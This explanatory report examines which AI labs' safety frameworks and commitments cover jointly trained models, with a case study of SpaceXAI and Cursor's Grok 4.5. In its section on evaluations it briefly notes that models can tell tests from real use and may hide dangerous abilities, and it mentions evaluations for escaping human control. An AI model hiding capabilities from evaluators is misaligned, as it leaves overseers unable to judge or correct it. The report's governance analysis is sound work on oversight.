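# Which safety commitments apply when AI labs pool compute and data

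## What do AI labs share, and what are they committed to?

Companies that compete to build artificial intelligence also rent computing hardware from one another, contribute training data to each other's projects and sometimes train a model together. Many of the companies that build the most capable models, usually called AI labs, have made public safety promises about which dangerous abilities they will look for in a new model and what they will do if they find one. They wrote nearly all of these promises for the case where a company trains its own model. The European Union and some US states have since made parts of this practice compulsory.

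### From data to product

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program and answer questions on many subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of such models into six stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

Developers start by gathering text, code and images, much of it from the internet. They then remove duplicates and whatever they do not want the model to learn. That can include dangerous knowledge, so whoever selects the data already has some control over safety.

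The first and largest training run, called pre-training, comes next. Over weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The result is a base model. Some developers use their own chips and others rent them. The owner of the hardware can switch it off, and usually guards the building where the weights are stored. Control of the weights is separate, because they are files and anyone with a copy can run the model and train it further. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, during training.

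Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on chosen examples, reward good answers, penalise bad ones, and alternate this with testing until the model meets their specifications. This affects what the model can do as well as how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of capability gains since the start of 2025 to post-training and to giving models more computing power while they work on an answer. Two companies that start from the same base model can therefore end up with models that have quite different abilities.

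The last steps are integration, release and monitoring. The developer adds an interface, tools such as web access, and often filters that block harmful requests or answers. These filters are separate from the weights, so a company that receives only the weights does not get them. Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, and whether to offer it to the developer's own staff, to customers through an online service, or to anyone as downloadable weights. Releasing the weights for download cannot be undone. The name on the product also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act places the duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

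A lab that works alone controls five things: the hardware, the data, the weights, the decision to release and the name on the product.

### Four ways of sharing

The lightest form of sharing is a compute lease, in which one company rents another's hardware and the owner gets no share in the model. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under a deal that runs to May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX also competes with Anthropic through its own AI division, SpaceXAI.

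In a data contribution, a company supplies training material and the recipient does the training. Labs seem to rarely contribute data alone. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition is a current but mixed example, since its members contribute both data and expertise to openly released models.

Co-development goes further, with two or more organisations jointly training one model under a contract called a joint development agreement. Each supplies hardware, data, staff or methods. SpaceXAI and Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, planned to launch their first joint model in July 2026, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026).

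Partners can also set up a separate company to train and own the model, but no such joint company is building a frontier model. The closest example is Noetra, a Japanese company with 44 investors, including Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. Its research team centres on engineers seconded from its core members and other organisations, and it will start on hardware operated by Japanese providers, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Its backers chose to focus on factories and robots because the American and Chinese leaders had become hard to catch up with in areas such as cyber defence, according to a Chinese summary of Nikkei's reporting, 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026).

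The table shows who usually holds each point of control in each arrangement, though the parties can reassign almost any of them by contract.

| Arrangement and example | Hardware | Data | Weights | Decision to release | Name on the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute lease (SpaceX and Anthropic) | The owner, who lets the tenant use it | Tenant | Tenant, on the owner's machines | Tenant | Tenant |
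| Data contribution (part of the Nemotron Coalition's work) | Recipient | Contributor selects, recipient filters and uses | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient |
| Co-development by contract (SpaceXAI and Cursor) | One partner or several | Several partners | One partner, or a copy for each | Whatever the partners agree | One partner or several |
| Joint company (Noetra, not at the frontier) | The joint company or an outside supplier | The joint company, partly from its shareholders | The joint company | The joint company's management | The joint company, or shareholders that build on the model |

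Co-development is the hardest row to fill in because almost nothing is fixed until the partners write their agreement, which outsiders seldom see. A joint company is much more like an ordinary lab, because one body can hold the weights and make the decisions. But it starts with no safety policy of its own, even if its shareholders have published policies for their own models.

### Frameworks, thresholds and evaluations

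A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Some companies call theirs a scaling policy. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed a voluntary commitment to publish such frameworks, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one.

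These frameworks mostly work by "if-then" rules. The company promises stronger safeguards or a halt if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", it promises safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. OpenAI later said that in June 2025, as its models came near the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and additional security controls.

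To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, a company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or by escaping human control. Biologists may write long questions about dangerous work and compare the model's answers with those of experts. In an uplift trial, researchers give novices access to the model and measure how much it helps them. The results need careful interpretation because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and a model that behaves differently during a test may hide a dangerous ability.

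METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine specify when or how often the company will run evaluations, which may be during training as well as before and after release. Eleven include measures to protect model weights from theft. Nine set conditions under which the company would hold back a release, and eight set conditions under which it would stop development. Commitments therefore differ even among companies that have frameworks, so a lab cannot assume that its partner has made the same ones.

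Each company judges for itself whether it has crossed a threshold, often on evidence that outsiders cannot see. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR had examined an earlier Anthropic assessment with access to the unredacted text, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing forecasts for future models.

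### Promise, contract and law

A framework is primarily a public promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework" and the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". Anthropic can also change the text when it likes, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. A lab's own board and staff can hold it to such a promise, and critics can embarrass it, but an outsider generally cannot sue just because the lab broke its word. Customers or investors whom the promise misled may have a claim under consumer-protection or securities law, but they would have to prove what that law requires.

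There is little evidence of how well labs keep such promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. It also notes that no standardised external audits of the frameworks exist.

A contract binds the companies that sign it, and as a rule only they can enforce it. They can claim damages, ask a court to order performance where the law allows, or end the contract. Bloomberg reported that either party to the SpaceX lease can end it with 90 days' notice. That right gives the landlord power over its tenant, whether or not the landlord uses it for safety reasons. Co-development partners could likewise write evaluations or a right of veto into their agreement. The public would have no right to enforce those clauses and might never learn that they exist.

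Laws bind a company whether or not it has promised anything, and public authorities enforce them. The European Commission supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can fine their providers. California's SB 53 requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which makes part of a formerly voluntary practice mandatory. The state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties.

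A voluntary promise and a legal duty are easy to confuse because they may cover the same test of the same model. Anthropic manages the most severe risks under its voluntary policy and addresses the definitions and requirements of SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. When a lab announces that it will test a joint model "under its framework", readers need to know which document it means to tell whether anyone could compel it to run the test.

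### Why sharing makes this difficult

Nearly every measure in the frameworks depends on the lab having control over the model. To protect the weights, a lab has to control every place where a copy is stored. A lab that leases its hardware relies on the owner to keep the machines physically secure, and a lab that co-develops a model relies on every partner that holds a checkpoint. Withholding a release works only if nobody else has both the right and the files to release the model. Similarly, a lab can halt its own development, but a partner with a recent checkpoint and enough chips can continue.

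Testing has a similar weakness. Suppose one company evaluates the base model, finds nothing above its thresholds and hands the weights to its partner. The partner then adds months of post-training on its own data, which may give the model abilities it lacked when it was tested. If the partner's framework does not require a new evaluation after post-training, each company could truthfully say that it had followed its own procedure, even though nobody had tested the model that customers use.

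The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that data and cloud providers, model developers and hosting platforms have different opportunities to assess and manage risk, and that limited information sharing between them makes it harder to work out which risks are most likely or would do most harm. A data contributor may know that its material includes sensitive biology but never see the finished model. The owner of a data centre may see how much power a training run uses without knowing what the model can do.

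For the threshold it has just met, Anthropic intends to collect and keep logs of all critical AI-development activities, and to have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. This is a demanding engineering project even inside one company, and the plan assumes that Anthropic can access all the logs. If half of the work took place on a partner's computers, Anthropic would first need the partner's permission to see the logs of that work.

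## Whose safety framework covers a jointly trained model?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have all published safety frameworks. Each company defined which models its framework covers, usually in a few words, and apparently considered only its own models. When two of these companies train a model together, that wording determines what each has promised about it, unless they agree otherwise.

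### Which models the frameworks cover

Whether a policy covers a jointly trained model can depend heavily on its wording. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on the risks of "Anthropic's models and actions". The report has to cover every model in public use, and any model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports.

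Anthropic's safety framework would clearly cover a model that Anthropic trained with a partner and sold under the Anthropic name. Coverage would be less clear if the partner sold the model. Few people would call it Anthropic's model, but helping to train it would be one of Anthropic's actions, so the risks of helping arguably belong in Anthropic's risk report. The framework's detailed requirements do not resolve this, because they concern models in use, and no clause deals with co-developed, licensed or acquired models.

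Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does refer to other companies in two places. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, reviews "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. This review would surely have to include a joint development agreement, although the policy gives no test for consistency. Anthropic may also redact the public version of a Risk Report to honour contractual obligations to third parties. A partner could therefore negotiate to keep information about the joint model secret, and the public would learn only that Anthropic had removed something.

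*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the other companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The table puts these quotations beside Anthropic's wording from July 2026. Companies revise these documents often, so the older wording may be out of date. None of the seven older clauses mentions a partner, a licensee or an acquired model.

| Company | What brings a model under the framework | How a joint model fits |
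|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Anthropic's models and actions" | Covered if Anthropic deploys it, and arguably if Anthropic only helps to train it |
| OpenAI | "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold"; at Critical, "a model under development" | Covered if OpenAI releases it; during training, only at the Critical threshold or for security controls |
| Google DeepMind | "frontier AI models or systems" that reach a critical capability level | Unclear, because the clause names no owner |
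| Meta | "a frontier AI" that reaches the critical risk threshold | Meta promises to stop development, presumably its own |
| Microsoft | "whether a model possesses a tracked capability" | Unclear, because the clause names no owner |
| Amazon | "an Amazon frontier model" | Depends on whether the joint model counts as Amazon's |
| Nvidia | The model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy set its risk category | Unclear, because the categories depend on the model and not on who made it |
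| xAI | "its AI models" | Depends on whether the joint model counts as xAI's |
| Mistral | No published framework by December 2025 | No framework of its own to apply |
| Cursor | No published framework by December 2025 | No framework of its own to apply |

Amazon and xAI tie their commitments to ownership, which works badly for a jointly trained model because each company can regard it as the other's. OpenAI's commitment at the High threshold covers deployment, so OpenAI would not break it if a partner released the model. The Google DeepMind and Microsoft clauses are too broad if read literally, because they would cover any model, including a competitor's. A reader has to add "that we develop" or "that we deploy", and for a joint model that choice decides whether the framework applies.

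*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines promises to protect model weights as measures against access by "unauthorized actors". A partner that receives a checkpoint under a contract is authorised, so handing over the weights would not break such a promise, even if the partner then stored them carelessly.

Anthropic recommends that all AI developers secure models that can automate AI research against the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, though it does not commit to doing so alone. Developers inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This seems to imply that a lab should be wary of giving its weights to a partner outside one, which would currently include every partner because no such regime exists.

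Mistral, a French lab that releases open-weight models, had signed the Seoul commitment to publish a framework, while Cursor had made no such promise. Without a published framework, outsiders have no text to hold either company to. Both companies may still run safety tests, and EU law may require Mistral to have a framework whatever it has promised.

### Two partners, two sets of promises

If both partners have frameworks, the simplest outcome is that both apply. Each company tests the model, compares the results with its own thresholds and adds whatever safeguards it has promised. Testing twice costs more than testing once, but it is unlikely to make the model less safe. This arrangement runs into trouble if the partners disagree, because each has its own decision-makers and neither company's framework can bind the other's executives. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the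 Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough and on the resulting development and deployment plans.

In the partnership between SpaceXAI and Cursor, only one side had a published safety framework. xAI wrote that its framework sets out thresholds and procedures it "may utilize" to make its AI models safer, which is a weak promise even for a model that is clearly its own. The framework included conditions for holding back a release but none for stopping development, so even if it applied in full to the joint model, xAI had not promised to stop training it. Cursor had made no comparable public promise about what it would do with the weights.

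Two companies can agree on a joint model's test results and still disagree about whether it needs stronger safeguards, because their thresholds differ. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A joint model might give novices a lot of help in making a known pathogen, but no more than several models already on the market. It could cross OpenAI's threshold, because none of those models existed in 2021, but it might not cross Meta's, because a malicious user could get the same help elsewhere.

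The labs' frameworks might also cover different risks. In the December 2025 editions, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's also covered AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind's added harmful manipulation. A model that could do much of an AI researcher's job might therefore cross a threshold in OpenAI's framework, while Meta's might have no threshold for that capability.

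Labs also promise different responses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that Amazon's and xAI's frameworks set conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Nvidia's set conditions for halting development but not deployment. If xAI and Nvidia trained a model together, only Nvidia would have promised to halt development under certain conditions, and only xAI would have promised to halt deployment.

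### Should the stricter framework win?

Applying the stricter of the two frameworks to the joint model would keep a careful lab from escaping its own promises by finding a careless partner. But it can be hard to say which framework is stricter overall, since one may have a lower threshold for biology while the other covers more kinds of risk.

The partners can apply the rule to each threshold separately, so they don't have to rank the documents. If the model crosses either company's threshold, it gets the safeguards that company promised. If both companies promised safeguards, it gets the stronger ones. In the OpenAI and Meta example, the joint model would get OpenAI's biology safeguards even though Meta saw no need for them. This version also covers the partnership in which only one company has a framework, since that company's thresholds would apply to the whole project.

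Using the framework of the partner with more promises has a drawback for the other partner, which would be bound by a document that someone else can rewrite. Anthropic's policy shows how far a rewrite can go. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces the promise to pause back to the first edition in 2023.

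Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company that agreed in 2025 to follow Anthropic's policy would now be following a quite different one. To avoid this, partners would have to name a particular version or agree that changes can only add protection.

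No company appears to have promised to adopt a partner's stricter rules. The closest thing is two commitments Anthropic has made about its competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it will not necessarily delay development or deployment in the meantime. The second commitment is stronger. It applies if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay its own highly capable models until it matched those competitors' overall safety. Both commitments concern separate companies with separate models, and Anthropic's competitors have no say in whether it has met them.

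### Should the company that releases the model decide?

The partners could instead follow the framework of whichever company releases the model. This would give the public one company to hold responsible. It also suits deployment promises like OpenAI's at the High threshold, because the company that runs the product is usually the one that can add filters and watch for misuse.

Training may last for months before anyone decides who will release the model. Some of the risks the frameworks address can arise during that time, such as theft of a checkpoint or internal use of the model by staff. If the partners follow only the releaser's framework, they may have no agreed rules for these risks until they know who the releaser is.

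A rule that applies the framework of whichever company releases the model would also be easy to abuse. Two labs could give the release to whichever had promised less, and if Cursor were the releaser, there might be no published framework. If each company released its own version, each framework would cover one version and neither would cover the shared base model. The rule seems useful for deciding who handles safeguards after release, but it is a poor substitute for promises about training.

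### Or does each framework bind only its own company?

Under the remaining rule, each company's framework covers only what that company does. This rule fits the published texts best, and it applies if the partners agree on nothing. A company can promise to test, to withhold its own release and to stop its own staff from working on a model, but it cannot promise these things for another company.

The rule requires more of a careful lab than it may first appear to. Supplying a checkpoint, supplying chips and seconding engineers are all acts, and Anthropic's policy refers to "actions", which leaves room to assess all of them. If Anthropic concluded that a partner could not keep a dangerous model secure, it could refuse the deal during the contract review. However, this would rest on Anthropic's own interpretation of its policy.

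The rule cannot make anyone responsible for the whole project, so the finished model could still go untested. Applying the safeguards of whichever partner's threshold the model crosses would do more to close such gaps than either alternative, but only if the partners write this into their contract.

### Training on while a partner pauses

If one partner paused, nothing in the published frameworks would stop the other from training a shared checkpoint further. Training would stop if the pausing company held the only copy, or if the contract required both partners' consent to continue.

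Sharing a checkpoint might even remove a reason to pause. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it gave a checkpoint of such a model to a partner that also competes with it, a competitor would have a highly capable model, and the condition for this particular promise would no longer hold. Anthropic's policy expressly leaves it free to pause anyway, but sharing the checkpoint would have weakened its commitment.

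Anthropic has paused some work without such a trigger. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities.

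These are decisions about Anthropic's own conduct, and a joint project would make them harder to carry out. If the delayed model were a joint one, the partner might start the training run on its own hardware. A partner with the weights could also use the new model for capabilities research from the first day of the 14-day wait and give Anthropic the results. Anthropic would then have kept to the wait while getting much of what the wait was meant to postpone. The announcement was not about joint models, so it is perhaps unfair to expect it to address this problem, but any lab that made a similar promise and then took on a partner would need to address it.

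A pause by one company may also do little while others continue. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of an uncertain future, but the same reasoning applies inside a partnership. If the other partner can carry on with the same checkpoint, the delay may last little longer than it takes to reorganise the work.

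### Promises that labs have made together

The Seoul commitments, as a shared promise, deal with joint work somewhat better than the signatories' separate frameworks do. The signatories undertook to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Because the promise covers development as well as deployment, it applies to a signatory that helps to train a joint model, whoever releases it. But each signatory sets its own thresholds, so the commitments would not resolve a disagreement between two signatories about a joint model.

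The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more recent, and all six companies that signed it build frontier models. President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check whether those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should oversee this work and ensure the company fixes any problems.

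The wording is close to the rule that each company answers only for itself. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes passages under which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and the controls apply to "their models during training and deployment". If Nvidia and Meta trained a model together, both would have promised controls, and each would have an auditor checking its own company's controls. Neither auditor would necessarily check the transfer of weights between the companies. If one partner had not signed, only the other would have promised an audit.

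The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and those meetings would be an obvious place to write a rule for jointly trained models.

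The signatories have since agreed that each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

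OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits that might suit joint models better. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Because the limits would depend on a property of the model, they would apply regardless of which company owned it or whose name was on the product.

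Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity, the measure in OpenAI's proposed limit, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that such a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that rewards good answers. If one company trained the base model and its partner did the post-training, the base model could stay under the limit while the partner added abilities that perplexity barely reflects. Labs have not yet agreed to this or any other limit.

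OpenAI made an older promise, in its 2018 Charter, that was explicitly about working with another lab. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race that left too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

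If OpenAI acted on this pledge, the result could well be a joint model, and the Charter has no rule for whose safety practices would then apply. The word "assisting" suggests that the other project would stay in charge, but OpenAI would presumably want to follow its own framework for its part of the work. The pledge also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough to success.

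It is unclear whether the pledge in OpenAI's Charter still stands. The Charter has no expiry date, and OpenAI wrote that the document would guide the company throughout the development of AGI. But OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the pledge, and it now competes hard with labs that also describe themselves as committed to safety. Under the November proposal, all labs would accept limits, instead of one lab agreeing to stop competing. A potential partner would be unwise to rely on the pledge without asking OpenAI to confirm it in a contract.

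### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

All of this assumes that companies keep their promises. The most detailed evidence on that concerns eight earlier commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models, protecting weights and reporting on safety. Fifteen companies made them in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. It gives a company a point for each indicator that the company's own documents, published by the end of 2024, show it had met.

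The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

The scores are better evidence of how little the public can check than of how companies behave, so they don't show that companies broke about half of their promises. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Companies may also have good reasons for saying little about security. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitment on weights made little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models.

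Weight security is one of the promises a partner in joint training most needs to rely on, but it has the least public evidence behind it. Partnerships could make disclosure worse, since a company may lack the authority to publish information it shares with another company. A prospective partner would have to ask for private evidence, which the public would not see.

The scope of these commitments can also leave a jointly trained model covered by only one partner's promises. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the most advanced one "produced by the company making the commitment". Suppose a strong lab and a weaker one jointly train a model that is more capable than the weaker lab's best model but less capable than the stronger lab's. Under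 the September wording, only the weaker lab's promises would cover it, even though the stronger lab has more experience of dangerous capabilities. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies or layers of the supply chain, which would at least make it possible to separate the duties of a data supplier from those of the company running the training.

No later study seems to score companies in the same detail. A rougher measure is whether the Seoul signatories published the frameworks they had promised, though this doesn't show whether they followed them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, there were twenty signatories by December 2025 but still only twelve published frameworks.

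Independent checks may produce better evidence. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. That commitment does not extend to reviewing whether its models were safe. The accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors, who could check whether controls work in practice, but Stan reports that the companies have set the auditors no deadline.

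## What have labs that built models together done about safety?

The model that SpaceXAI and Cursor jointly trained and released in July 2026 is the clearest case so far of how partners handle safety in practice. SpaceXAI put its brand on the model and published the safety tests, while Cursor mostly published coding results.

Three other partnerships divide the work differently. Nvidia and Mistral agreed to train an open base model with help from seven other companies. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's hardware and let Microsoft build products on them. Apple is basing its own models on Google's Gemini.

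### From a compute deal to a joint model

The partnership between SpaceXAI and Cursor started as something close to a compute lease. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI two months earlier, agreed to give Cursor access to xAI's chips. SpaceX also got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year, and would pay $10 billion for the collaboration if it did not, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). In its announcement, Cursor said that a lack of compute had held back its training and that it would now use xAI's Colossus supercomputer, but it did not mention safety.

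Cursor reportedly planned to use tens of thousands of these chips to train Composer 2.5, its own coding model. The two companies also began training a model together. By June, staff at SpaceX and Tesla had tried the joint model, according to Elon Musk, who runs both companies. Staff at a third firm, Tesla, therefore had access before anyone had published a safety test. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI and Cursor could ship their first joint AI model* also reported that the partners had delayed the launch to make the model more efficient.

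They released it on 8 July as Grok 4.5, using xAI's existing brand. It was available through SpaceXAI's developer service and to every Cursor user, but not in the EU at first. SpaceX did not complete its purchase of Cursor until 14 August, so Grok 4.5 was the product of two separate companies for its first five weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Cursor as already acquired, while Peers' *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* called it a "soon-to-be subsidiary".

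Cursor and SpaceXAI describe Cursor's contribution differently. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor says it trained the model "jointly with SpaceXAI", using trillions of tokens (fragments of text) that record how programmers and AI agents work with code. Cursor adds in *Grok 4.5 is now available!* that this training started from a new pre-trained model. SpaceXAI describes the contribution in a footnote as "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data".

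Cursor looks like a co-developer in its own account and more like a data contributor in SpaceXAI's. Outsiders could reasonably expect more of a co-developer, because it could test the model during training and a data contributor usually could not.

Pooling data also made one of the tests unreliable. Cursor disclosed that an old copy of its codebase was accidentally included in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, Cursor's coding test. Cursor left the test out of its comparison and removed the codebase from the training data for future models.

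Leaks into the training data could also make a safety test misleading. If the answers to a virology exam leaked, the model would look more dangerous than it was. If the requests used to check whether a model refuses to help leaked, it might look safer than it was. A partner that supplies both data and tests has to keep the tests out of the training data.

### What SpaceXAI tested and when it published

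The newsletter *Model Drop* noted the day after the release that Grok 4.5 had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and test results. Cursor announced new safeguards for the model's cybersecurity abilities but gave no results for them. SpaceXAI's card is dated 14 July, six days after the release, and the company revised it on 20 July. SpaceXAI may well have finished the tests before the release, but it did not publish the results until people were already using the model.

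SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 includes tests of hacking, biology and chemistry. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on it with safeguards off, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 78.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of harmful or borderline requests in SpaceXAI's own hacking test.

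Grok 4.5 also scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to help with laboratory problems. Expert virologists recruited by the test's creators averaged about 22%. SpaceXAI still called the model's biological and chemical knowledge "solid but sub-threshold" and concluded that it would give limited practical help to someone already trained. The card does not give a threshold score, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to it.

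The two versions of the card also differ on how SpaceXAI ran some tests. The first version of SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) stated that two multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge ran with the release safeguards on. The revised version reports the same scores, 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry, but states that these tests ran without safeguards. Either one description was wrong or the safeguards made no difference to the scores.

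Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer can get from it. A partner with its own copy of the weights, or a thief with a stolen copy, could get something closer to what the model produces when tested with safeguards off. For a joint model, the test without safeguards may matter more, because more than one company may hold a copy of the weights.

According to the card, outside companies and Cursor ran some of the coding tests. The card lists no outside evaluator for the hacking, biology or chemistry tests.

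It is also unclear how well the safety results apply to Grok 4.5 in Cursor. SpaceXAI wrote that its results on refusing harmful requests also applied to Grok Build, as its own coding tool was then called. It made no such statement about Cursor, although every Cursor user could use the model. Results could differ there because filters can vary between products and Cursor had added its own safeguards.

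### Which framework covered the joint model?

A new edition of xAI's safety framework took effect on 30 June, eight days before Grok 4.5 came out. In it, xAI (2026) promises to proceed with development, release or use only if it judges a model's risks acceptable. The December 2025 edition set no such condition for development. The new edition also calls xAI's evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". The new promise is much firmer, although xAI still decides which risks are acceptable.

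The framework covers "xAI's frontier AI models, such as Grok" and makes no provision for co-developers, so the joint model's name largely determined whether the framework applied. If the partners had called it Composer, which is Cursor's brand, xAI could have argued that the model belonged to Cursor. If Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on xAI's chips as planned, the same machines produced both a model under xAI's framework and one from a company that had published no framework by December 2025.

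SpaceXAI described some tests in the Grok 4.5 card as "safety-threshold evaluations" but did not name the framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April before the jointly built Grok 4.5, had named it, and so did SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, the next model made with Cursor. The omission may have been an oversight, since Grok 4.6 was also a joint project, but readers had to guess whose thresholds SpaceXAI meant.

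The published tests also don't cover everything in the framework. xAI lists four main areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The April card assessed manipulation, but neither card for the models made with Cursor has a section on it. SpaceXAI may have tested for manipulation without publishing the results.

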